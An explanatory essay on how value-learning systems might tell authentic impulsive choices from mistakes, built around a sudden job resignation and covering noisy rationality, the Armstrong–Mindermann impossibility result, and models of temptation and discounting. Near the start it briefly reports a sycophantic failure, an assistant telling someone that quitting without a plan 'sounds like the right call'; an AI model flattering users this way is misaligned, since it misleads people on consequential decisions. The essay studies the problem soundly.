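# Telling impulsive but authentic choices from mistakes when machines learn human values

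## Why are impulsive choices a problem for a system that learns what people value?

Value learning is the attempt to build machines that infer what people care about from their actions, statements or ratings. A value learner is a system that does this and acts on the result, for example by recommending films, steering a household robot or answering messages on someone's behalf. The simplest designs treat every choice as a sign of what the person prefers. Economists call this idea revealed preference, and *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as naive because people often fail to act in the way that best achieves their goals. Sudden choices are the hardest case for this idea. A choice made in a moment and barely justified may be authentic, meaning that it expresses what the person cares about, whether or not they deliberated or can explain it. It may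 also be a mistake, meaning that it fails by a standard the person accepts.

Suppose someone with a secure job decides one afternoon to resign. They book a one-way ticket abroad and ask an AI assistant to send the resignation letter. The only reason they give is "I just knew".

Assistants already get requests close to this one. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a random sample of one million conversations with the company's Claude models. In about 6 percent of them, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives, and 26 percent of that group asked about work and careers. One failure Anthropic wants to train away is a model telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". A model would also get the case wrong if it talked every such person out of leaving.

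### Five readings of the resignation

The person may have wanted to leave for years and only found the occasion that afternoon. In that case, the resignation reflects a settled preference, even though it happened suddenly. Maertz and Campion, in *Profiles in Quitting* (2004), interviewed 159 people about the last time they had quit a job, and 52 of them had planned to leave if a certain thing happened. For 45 of the 52, that thing was another job offer. But a plan can also depend on a last straw, such as one more insult from a supervisor, and colleagues who didn't know about the plan would see only a sudden exit.

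Or the person may have quit on a passing impulse. In the same interviews, 41 people (26 percent) had left with no other job offer and no plan. Maertz and Campion asked everyone whether they had felt anger or other negative feelings towards the employer when they decided to leave, on a scale from 1 (no) to 3 (yes). The unplanned leavers averaged 2.27, against 1.68 for people who left for another job. The higher average fits the picture of someone who storms out, but the researchers suspected that the group also included calm "drifters", who move in and out of work without much dissatisfaction. Estimates of how common impulsive quitting is also depend on what counts as impulsive. In a study of how people resign, reported in The Psychologist, only 4 percent of cases were impulsive, typically after an incident or a long build-up of frustration.

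A third possibility is a false belief. The economist Bernheim (2016) gives the example of Norma, who must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, but she takes the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it holds bananas. Her choice is still good evidence of her taste in fruit to anyone who knows what she thought was in the box. The person with the one-way ticket might likewise wrongly believe that a friend abroad has a job waiting, or that the office is about to close.

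The person's preferences may also have really changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to have switched to a simpler way of deciding, while others wavered without any pattern. Keswani and colleagues want an AI system to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or wandering attention, but they add that a record of choices is a poor way to tell the two apart.

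Finally, the resignation could be an arbitrary pick. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein takes from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser the distinction between choosing, which people do for reasons, and picking, which they do when they are indifferent between the options. The standard examples are trivial, like taking one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. But Ullmann-Margalit warned in *Opting* (1984/85) that people could also pick between two whole ways of life if their reasons for each were balanced. In a related case, the person is not indifferent but cannot rank the options, because their reasons don't settle which is better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom.

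Each reading calls for different help, both with the letter and in whatever the assistant does for this person later.

| Reading | Help with the letter | Lesson for later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Settled preference, expressed quickly | Send it, and check the notice period | Stop putting job security first |
| Passing impulse | Draft it and hold it until morning | Keep the earlier picture of what the person wants |
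| False belief | Correct the fact and let the person decide again | Learn what they were hoping for, and ignore which option they took |
| Real change in what the person wants | Send it | Give older choices less weight |
| Arbitrary pick | Help either way, and mention which option is easier to undo | Learn almost nothing |

Sending the resignation letter makes sense whether the person has long wanted to quit or has recently had a real change of mind, so an assistant deciding only what to do this afternoon could ignore the difference. But the difference will matter next month, when the assistant has to judge what else the person wants. If they had wanted to quit all along, their years in the job were misleading evidence of what they valued, and their other steady habits may mislead too. If they changed, those years were good evidence until recently and are now just out of date.

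### How a value learner interprets a choice

Most work on the problem splits a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including all biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) used this split in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and proved that behaviour alone is not enough to infer them.

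Inferring the reward function from behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a model of assistance. A person and a robot share a task, and the person's reward function, which the robot does not know at first, determines how well both of them do. In this model, an assistant's job is to serve what the person values, and the request to send the letter is evidence of those values, though not necessarily conclusive.

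To get from behaviour to reward, the learner needs some assumption about the planner. The common one is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, and their errors are random. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write it, the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the best option. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widespread method for training chatbots on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, relies on the same assumption. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach gives β one fixed value for all the feedback.

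To apply the formula to the resignation, suppose that β is 1 and the learner considers only two hypotheses. Either staying in a secure job is worth 3 units more to this person than leaving, or leaving is worth 3 units more than staying. Under the first hypothesis, the formula gives about a 5 percent chance that the person resigns by mistake. Under the second, it gives about a 95 percent chance that they resign. Suppose also that years of steady work have made the learner 99 percent sure of the first hypothesis. A resignation is about 20 times likelier if the person prefers leaving, so the resignation letter raises the probability of that hypothesis from 1 percent to 17 percent. The learner still concludes that the resignation was probably a mistake.

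If the person then finds a second secure job and walks out of it in the same way, the probability that they prefer leaving rises to 80 percent, not counting the ordinary days in between. After a third sudden resignation, it reaches 99 percent.

The learner's confidence in that calculation came entirely from repetition. If the person had resigned in a flash of temper each time and regretted it by the next morning, the learner would still end up 99 percent sure that they prefer to leave. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes this failure with the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Human error is often systematic, and a model that allows only for random error will mistake a systematic error for a preference once it has happened often enough. The opposite failure gets less attention. A person may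 emigrate or leave a career once in a lifetime and mean it completely, but a noisy rationality model more readily attributes an act to chance when it happens only once.

The stakes also affect what the learner infers. If the gap in the example doubles from 3 units to 6, the chance of an accidental resignation falls to 1 in 400, and a single resignation letter raises the learner's estimate from 1 percent to 80 percent. Noisy rationality thus implies that people seldom make mistakes when the stakes are high, which is doubtful. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of evidence that people make big decisions more carelessly than ordinary ones, though she did not know how conclusive it was.

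A deeper problem is that the formula can explain a surprising act only as preference or noise, while the resignation has at least five possible explanations. The formula handles an arbitrary pick well enough, because it gives nearly even odds when two options are worth almost the same. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly describes people who choose at random between two similar options they cannot tell apart. False beliefs are harder to fit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. Someone who has never lived abroad cannot do that for living abroad. The formula also cannot represent a change in what the person wants, unless the designer lets the utilities change over time. And with one fixed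 β, the learner gives a choice made during an angry afternoon the same weight as one made after a month of thought.

Designers can add the missing pieces, such as a model of temptation in which rewards carry more weight as they get closer. But before they can model error, they have to decide what counts as an error.

### What would make the resignation a mistake?

Bernheim argues that it is circular to define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, because we find those preferences by looking at the choices that were not mistakes. Identifying mistakes therefore requires some other standard, and the literature offers several.

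- The person lacked information. For Bernheim a choice loses its claim to respect when it comes from a misunderstanding of how the options lead to outcomes, as Norma's did.
- The person later reversed the choice, or tried to. Asking for the old job back would count.
- The person regrets it, in the sense of wishing they had chosen otherwise. Some of this regret is predictable. Next Big Idea Club's *Before You Quit, Read This* puts the regrets that followed the wave of resignations after the pandemic down to a "honeymoon-hangover effect", in which satisfaction with a new job starts high and then sinks.
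- The person does not endorse it on reflection. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, proposes a test of this kind. It favours "confirmed choices", the ones that people would want themselves to repeat when someone comes to evaluate them, and ranks these above choices that merely come with reasons.
- The choice made the person's life go worse. Sunstein, in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), would have regulators presume in favour of informed and unbiased choices, but would let evidence about welfare overturn the presumption, since people can knowingly choose ends that are bad for them.

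These standards can conflict when applied to the same letter. Suppose the person knew exactly how long their savings would last and what the visa allowed. Three weeks after landing, homesick, they ask for the old job back, but the employer has filled it. Two years later they are poorer and in worse health than they would have been at home, yet they say, calmly and without regret, that leaving was right and they would do it again. The resignation was a mistake by the standards of reversal and well-being, but not by those of information, regret and reflection.

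Bernheim and Sunstein would probably disagree about whether to overrule that person. In Bernheim's view, an observer who values health or money more than the person does only has a different opinion, and no objective ground for overruling them. In Sunstein's view, the damage to the person's life could be reason enough to do so.

Or suppose the person left because they believed the friend's job offer, but the job didn't exist. They found other work within a month, love it there and have never wanted to go back. Now only the information standard counts the resignation as a mistake, which contradicts the person's own settled opinion.

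Conflict with a person's stated goals may be a less reliable sign of a mistake than it seems. UCLA Anderson Review's *When a Mistake Isn't* discusses a review of more than 175 papers on trade-offs by Franklin Shaddy, Ayelet Fishbach and Itamar Simonson, who think researchers are too quick to treat such conflicts as mistakes. A dieter who eats a doughnut after a hard session at the gym may be balancing two goals rather than failing at one. Similarly, someone who told the assistant in January that they were saving for a flat, then bought a one-way ticket, may have had several goals and mentioned only the flat.

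It is also unclear which version of the person should apply the standard. Preferences exist at several levels and change over time, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this leaves open which level a system should treat as authoritative. Large decisions make the question harder because they can change the person who later looks back on them. *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay on opting, describes in a note a man who was reluctant to become a father because parenthood had made his friends boring, and he feared it would do the same to him. He had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. He had disapproved of the person he would become, but once he was a father he approved of himself. *Big Decisions* asks whether he decided rightly, who is asking that question, and on whose behalf anyone could answer it.

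## Can behaviour alone show that a choice was a mistake?

Behaviour alone cannot show that a choice was a mistake, even to a learner that could predict everything the person would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann count a choice as a mistake when another available action scores higher on the person's own reward function. Their proof implies that the same behaviour always fits both a reward function on which the resignation was a mistake and one on which it was the best available action.

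### Every reward function fits every policy

A policy is a complete rule for behaviour: for each situation the person could be in, it gives the action they would take. Given a reward function R, whose values here lie between −1 and 1, a planner p produces a policy, written p(R). If π is the policy the person actually follows, a planner and a reward function form a compatible pair when

p(R) = π

so that together they predict exactly what the person does.

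Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's task as easy as they can by assuming that it already knows π in full, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. The learner can find out nothing more by watching the person, and only has to work out which compatible pair is right.

They then prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

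A planner that ignores its input is a silly model of a person, but the learner needs a reason to reject it, and behaviour does not supply one. The same point holds in terms of probability. The chance of seeing π if the reward function is R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Nobody can calculate this without P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. The learner that put a 17 percent chance on "this person prefers leaving" after one resignation could do so only because its designer had fixed noisy rationality as the planner in advance.

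### Four explanations of one resignation

Suppose the person can only resign or stay, and staying has a reward of 0. All four pairs below predict that the person resigns on the angry afternoon.

| Planner | Reward for resigning | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | Send the letter |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | Try to stop the resignation |
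| Resigns whatever the rewards are | 0 | Either, since nothing is at stake |
| Takes the highest reward when calm, resigns when angry | −1 | Hold the letter until the person is calm |

The first three are examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. They fit the behaviour perfectly but don't really explain how the person succeeds or fails at getting what they want. In the first, whatever the person does is by definition what they most wanted. The second reverses both the person's wants and how they choose, so whatever they do is what they least wanted. In the third, the person wants nothing.

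Few people would take the second or third explanation seriously. But an assistant might hesitate between the first and fourth, because they correspond to the settled preference and the passing impulse.

Later behaviour can't decide between those two explanations, because a reward function can give the same action different values in different situations. If the person calms down and asks for the job back, the fourth explanation looks better, but the first still fits if resigning had a reward of 1 on the angry afternoon and asking for the job back had a reward of 1 the next morning. The person would then have got what they wanted on both days. Saying "that was a mistake" doesn't settle the matter either, because speaking is also an action, and a reward-maximising planner will say those words whenever saying them has the highest reward.

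With the reward function wide open, the assistant cannot guarantee the person a good outcome either. Drawing on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann give a lower limit on the shortfall, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some compatible reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible:

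max over R of Shortfall(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Shortfall(π′, R)

Here π is the assistant's policy, and π′ ranges over all the policies available to it. If each of the two actions can be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible shortfall is 2, when the assistant brings about an action worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Sending the letter risks a shortfall of 2, and so does blocking it. If the assistant tosses a coin to decide, its expected shortfall is at most 1, whichever action the person values. No policy that relies on behaviour alone can guarantee a smaller expected shortfall.

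### Why more observation does not help

Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are milder. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, is harmless because it doesn't change any choice. Another ambiguity is that a single environment reveals only some of a person's preferences. For example, someone who has only been offered secure jobs has never shown how they would respond to a risky one. A learner can resolve this by watching the person in enough different environments, provided the person acts optimally in all of them.

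Without that condition, a new environment only makes the policy longer, and the proof applies to policies of any length. For example, a person who walks out of three jobs may love leaving or have a temper that every job sets off.

Economists have their own version of inverse reinforcement learning, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields have arrived at closely related mathematics. Under a standard assumption, the economists' models give choice probabilities of the same form as noisy rationality, but they explain the randomness differently. In these models, the person always takes the best option, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them.

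The person for whom staying is worth 3 units more than leaving still has about a 5 percent chance of resigning. Under noisy rationality, that resignation is an error. In the economists' model, it was correct because something the observer could not see made leaving the better option that day. The two models assign the same probability to every choice, so no record of choices can favour one over the other. But the assistant should hold the resignation letter if the first model is right and send it if the second is.

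### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. A learner could do the same, in the hope that the sensible explanation of a person is simpler than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this hope with a standard measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

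Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function gives the policy π. This step takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But a few extra lines are enough to turn a program for π into a degenerate pair. The zero-reward pair uses "do what the policy does" as its planner and a reward of zero. The reward-maximising pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. All the degenerate pairs in the table are therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest possible explanation. In a talk on the result, Armstrong's typical example of such a simple explanation was "humans are fully rational", which implies that nobody has ever made a mistake.

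Sensible explanations have a problem of their own. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward it receives and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel out:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both the values attributed to a person and the assumption about how they act on those values gives another explanation that fits the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the formal description. If the sensible explanation is that the person values security and briefly lost their temper, an almost equally simple one is that they hate security, have acted against their own wishes for years, and finally got something right by accident.

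A learner that strictly prefers simpler explanations would still favour the version without the minus signs, but only slightly. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves the weight of an explanation, so if the reversal adds three bits, the learner favours the original by 8 to 1. Watching the person for longer would not change that ratio, because both versions predict the same behaviour.

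These results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which a single character stood for the sensible explanation, making it the simplest, but the designer would need to know that explanation already. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which building the degenerate pairs and reversing the signs adds at most a small amount c to the length. The proof relies heavily on this definition, but ordinary languages seem to satisfy it, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop.

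Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, and that reversing the signs adds little complexity. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three arguments for this. First, a sensible explanation has to contain a great deal of detail about people's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number can change what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person over time, so any particular explanation includes judgements that the behaviour does not settle. Third, people have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

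These arguments leave room for doubt. The sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If a human brain contains something like goals and a separate process for pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour might contain both parts. The degenerate pairs would have to include that program too, which would make them slightly longer. The failed search is weak evidence, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour in any form. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity might lead to the sensible explanation, though its mirror image would be only a few bits longer.

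Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it does not help to prefer explanations that are fast to run as well as short, as one might because brains have to act quickly. The planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy. The other two degenerate pairs also remain viable, but only if the planner can read the reward function's code.

### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, and he considers it wide open.

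A perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces that person's behaviour. It would predict the angry resignation and, if it acted on their behalf, would resign for them. To do better than the person, the assistant needs a model of their mistakes to determine which parts of their behaviour to keep. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy, the usual measure of a learner's progress, cannot identify the right error model, because a model that treats the resignation as a mistake may predict behaviour just as well as one that treats it as a success.

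He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. Rawat and Rust describe a large success in which Google Maps learned a reward function for routes from 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Most people who miss a turning wanted to take it, so the designers of such a system can agree on what counts as an error, though they would find it much harder to agree on whether a resignation was one.

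Christiano also doubts that a complete science of the brain would solve the problem. He thinks it would more likely show that the question was not well defined.

### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless interpret one another all the time. If a colleague storms out after a manager insults them, most onlookers will suspect temper. The proof applies to human onlookers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about values and rationality that people did not learn from observation alone. One example is "Anger makes people do things they don't want to do." Another is that someone who regrets a choice probably made a mistake.

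The need for such assumptions is a version of David Hume's point that facts alone don't imply what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this point to the data that train AI systems, where a person's choice of one answer over another might come from a deep commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding. A designer who assumes only a general framework, such as a utility function, and lets data fill in the numbers has still made a normative assumption by choosing that framework.

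How many assumptions a learner would need is an open question. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic answer. In the optimistic one, designers label a few examples, such as labelling it a bias when an irrelevant number sways someone's judgement. The learner then uses these labels to interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, which contain far more information about what people count as a mistake. Without some labels, these texts are only more behaviour, and a paper on impulsiveness would be evidence only that its author wanted to write it.

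The pessimistic answer is that preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate them. The learner would sort those examples correctly and then go wrong on new ones. Impulsiveness could easily be such a case. Some people love spontaneity and would count a sudden trip abroad among the best things they ever did, while others act on whims they wish they could resist. Whether sudden decisions are labelled as a bias or as a preference, the label would be wrong for one of these groups.

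Designers might instead try to copy the ability that people use to interpret each other. Armstrong points out that this ability may be just as entangled with the rest of the brain, in which case the learner would already need to understand people to extract it. In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The person might resign in anger but disapprove if an assistant proposed the same resignation on a calm day. The difference would point to a bias in one response, though the learner would still need an assumption about which one to trust. The comparison would also miss any bias that affects both.

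Even a modest assumption can rule out an explanation for a choice before the learner observes any behaviour. Suppose a designer builds in the assumption that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This is plausible for most people most of the time, but a learner that applied it strictly would attribute a sudden resignation to temper or new information, never to a real change in what the person wants.

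A comment on *reward learning summary*, a list of Armstrong's results on the subject, proposes a more general assumption, which would score each planner by the average reward it earns across many possible reward functions and favour high scorers. This would count heavily against a planner that seeks the lowest reward, and so against the mirror-image explanations. But a planner that always takes the best option scores higher than one that sometimes takes a worse option in anger, so the rule would also push the learner towards treating every impulse as something the person wanted.

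Someone also has to choose the assumptions. *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* warns that programmers who correct an "error" in a value learner are often putting their own preferences into it. If a system sends the resignation letter, a programmer who would never leave a secure job may sincerely believe that the system has a bug.

Looking inside a person's decision process could supply some of the information that behaviour leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She may want to win the money, or to flatter Bob by letting him win. She calls, which fits either aim, but the process behind the call would differ. If she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was good, she wants the money. If she estimated it from Bob's confident manner and called because she expected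 to lose, she wants to flatter him. In a program, variable names might reveal which process is running. A brain has no such labels, so an observer would need further assumptions to know what its parts stand for.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended the problem from what people want to what they believe and perceive. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's behaviour reveals its model of the world, including its beliefs about cause and effect. Several models often fit the same behaviour, and they can imply different actions when circumstances change. If the person resigned because of a false belief, the learner may be unable to tell from behaviour which belief it was, and so which fact to correct.

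Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result about perception. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and learns from the outcomes. A biased person misperceives some outcomes. If u is the chance that they see a success as a success, and v the chance that they see a failure as a success, then an option that really succeeds with probability μ will seem to them to succeed with probability

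ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

Someone whose job goes well on half of all days, and who mistakes half of the bad days for good ones, has u = 1 and v = 0.5. They act exactly like a clear-sighted person whose job goes well on 75 percent of days. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, classifiers given up to 800 choices per person identified the biased people 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

Biechy and colleagues also found that an observer can detect strong confirmation bias by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a person with the bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell them apart. The method can fail when the misperception does not depend on what the person already believes. It also gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's result only by assuming in advance what a biased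 person is like. Without that assumption, someone who keeps choosing a failing option might simply enjoy it. An assistant also could not use the method on a resignation, which happens once. Biechy and colleagues think that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

Asking the person is a gentler way to get more information. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds would produce the same personal records but call for different actions, no quantity of records lets a system do better than chance in both. In its example, someone is deciding whether to join a group. Their messages and reported feelings are the same in both worlds, which differ only in a preference about commitment that the person has not yet expressed. A direct and reliable statement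 of that preference would distinguish the two worlds. But calling a statement reliable involves a normative assumption, and the reliability of "I just knew", said on an angry afternoon, is in doubt.

Behaviour can reveal more when researchers assume more about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that people improve with practice, so that their average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best for them, though not how much better it is than the others. When the same choice keeps recurring, the observer does this by assuming that the person's most recent choice is what they want most. Over many rounds, the observer's total shortfall exceeds the limit on the person's own by at most 1. If someone has resigned once, the method would conclude that they most want to resign. The guarantee would offer little protection,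 because it allows for early mistakes and this person may never face the choice again.

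## Does it help to assume a model of how impulses work?

Assuming a model of impulses helps a value learner when the model is right, although even the right model can leave the person's values unclear. With such a model, the learner can explain a choice by temptation as well as by preference or noise, and can work out what the person would have chosen without the temptation. The best-known model is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward carries far more weight when it is about to arrive.

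### Hyperbolic discounting and the gym

Someone who discounts hyperbolically multiplies the value of a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits, and 0 for going home. With k = 1, an immediate reward counts in full, a reward one step away counts for half, and a reward two steps away counts for a third.

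Before the person joins, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so joining and exercising beats going home. At the gym door, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Now going home is better. The rewards are the same as before, but the unpleasant part is closer. Exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, is the only kind of discounting that never produces such a reversal.

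What the person does depends on how they deal with the reversal. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned. A naive person doesn't foresee that their preference will change, so they join, go home and end up with −1. A sophisticated person foresees that they would turn back at the door, so they never join. All three have the same reward function, but a learner that took their behaviour at face value would conclude that one likes exercise, another likes paying for gyms, and the last has no interest in getting fit.

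The model can explain the sudden resignation if the relief comes at once and the loss comes later. Suppose the relief has a reward of 10 on the day, and losing the job has a reward of −16 a day later. On the angry afternoon, resigning is worth 10 − 16/2 = 2, which is more than the 0 for staying. Thirty days earlier, the same resignation would have been worth 10/31 − 16/32, or about −0.18, so the person would have said they did not intend to leave.

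But many resignations have the opposite timing. Telling the manager, worrying about money and packing up a flat all come first, and the rewards of a new life may take months to arrive. As with exercise, hyperbolic discounting would then make people put off leaving for too long, and resigning would mean overcoming their impatience. Hyperbolic discounting therefore gives a learner reason to distrust choices whose rewards come quickly, but not sudden choices in general, and the assistant can't tell from "I just knew" when the person expects the rewards.

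### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues built a learner that considers temptation alongside other explanations. It starts with a large set of possible people. Each combines particular tastes and beliefs with a level of random noise, a value of k and a type, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The learner calculates how likely each possible person would be to act as the real one did, then applies Bayes' rule:

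P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

Here θ is one of the possible people, and P(θ) is the probability the learner assigned to that person before observing any behaviour. The result is a joint estimate of what someone wants and how they make mistakes.

The test cases were simple maps on which someone walks to lunch. In one, the walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop just before reaching it. A simple preference for donuts explains this poorly, because another branch of the same shop was closer to the starting point. The learner infers that the walker either chooses very erratically or is naive, having set out for the café and given in when the donuts were near. If the walker is naive, they must value the café more than the donuts, or they would not have headed for it, but not much more, or they would have walked past the shop.

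In another case, the walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop, as a sophisticated person might. If the learner is unsure what the walker knows, it also has to consider that the walker may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route and didn't know it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café and rated several explanations of a new walk from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was that the walker gave in to temptation when they went to the donut shop, or avoided it when they took the detour. In another experiment, people saw no earlier walks and did not know whether the walker had accurate information. They wrote their own explanations (31 people for the donut shop and 40 for the detour). False beliefs and simple preferences ranked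 above temptation, both among the subjects and in the model.

People therefore favoured temptation as the explanation when they already had evidence of what the walker usually wanted. An assistant that has known someone for years has better grounds for calling their resignation an impulse than one that has just met them, provided their past behaviour reflects what they want.

In a last experiment, the same walker chose the donut shop twice and the café once, taking the detour to reach the café. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model built by Evans and colleagues put the probability that the walker prefers the café at 0.59, despite the single visit, because avoiding temptation explains the detour well.

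Of 50 subjects, 54 percent agreed. The reported 95 percent interval is plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. If each subject gave one answer, the usual calculation would make the interval about twice as wide. So the experiment does not show that most people favour the café, though it suggests that many consider more than how often someone chose each option. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, since the judges may share the model's errors. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a different standard.

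### How a known bias can make choices more informative

A learner with the correct model of a bias can sometimes infer more about a biased agent's rewards than about a perfectly rational agent's. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan demonstrated this with simulated agents, which they gave systematic biases by altering the equations that a rational agent would use to plan.

The gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner knows the costs of joining and exercising, 1 and 16, but not the value of the benefits. If a perfectly patient person joins and exercises, the benefits must be worth more than 17, but they could be worth 18 or 1,000. If a naive person with k = 1 joins and then turns back at the door, the benefits must be worth more than 27, or the person would not have joined, and less than 32, or the person would have gone in.

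Chan, Critch and Dragan found an equally large danger in the opposite case. When a learner treated a systematically biased agent as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess before it observed any behaviour.

### Dual-self models

Economists also model impulses as a conflict between two selves. In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a far-sighted "planner" and a series of short-sighted "doers", but applied this model only to saving. (Their planner is only one part of the person, unlike the planner in value learning.) *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) develops a version that covers other decisions.

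In their model, the short-sighted self makes every choice and cares only about the present period. The far-sighted self cares about all periods and has the same tastes within each one. It can change what the short-sighted self wants by exerting self-control, but this is unpleasant for both. In the simplest version, the cost of choosing action a is

C(a) = Γ · [max u − u(a)]

where u(a) is the immediate utility of the action, max u is the immediate utility of the most tempting one available, and Γ measures how hard self-control is. The person behaves as if they were maximising their total utility over time, minus these costs.

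Suppose someone can have one unit of utility now or two in the next period, and that Γ is 1.5. Ignoring ordinary discounting, taking the single unit gives them 1 and waiting gives them 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.5, so they take the single unit. If they had to choose one period earlier, neither option would offer anything immediately, so choosing the two units would require no self-control, and they would choose them.

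Hyperbolic discounting and the dual-self model predict the same reversal but explain it differently. In the dual-self model, two units are always worth more than one, but waiting for them is too unpleasant when the single unit is within reach. If the unpleasantness of self-control belongs in the reward function, taking the single unit was the person's best available choice. Otherwise it was a mistake, because they gave up a larger reward for a smaller one.

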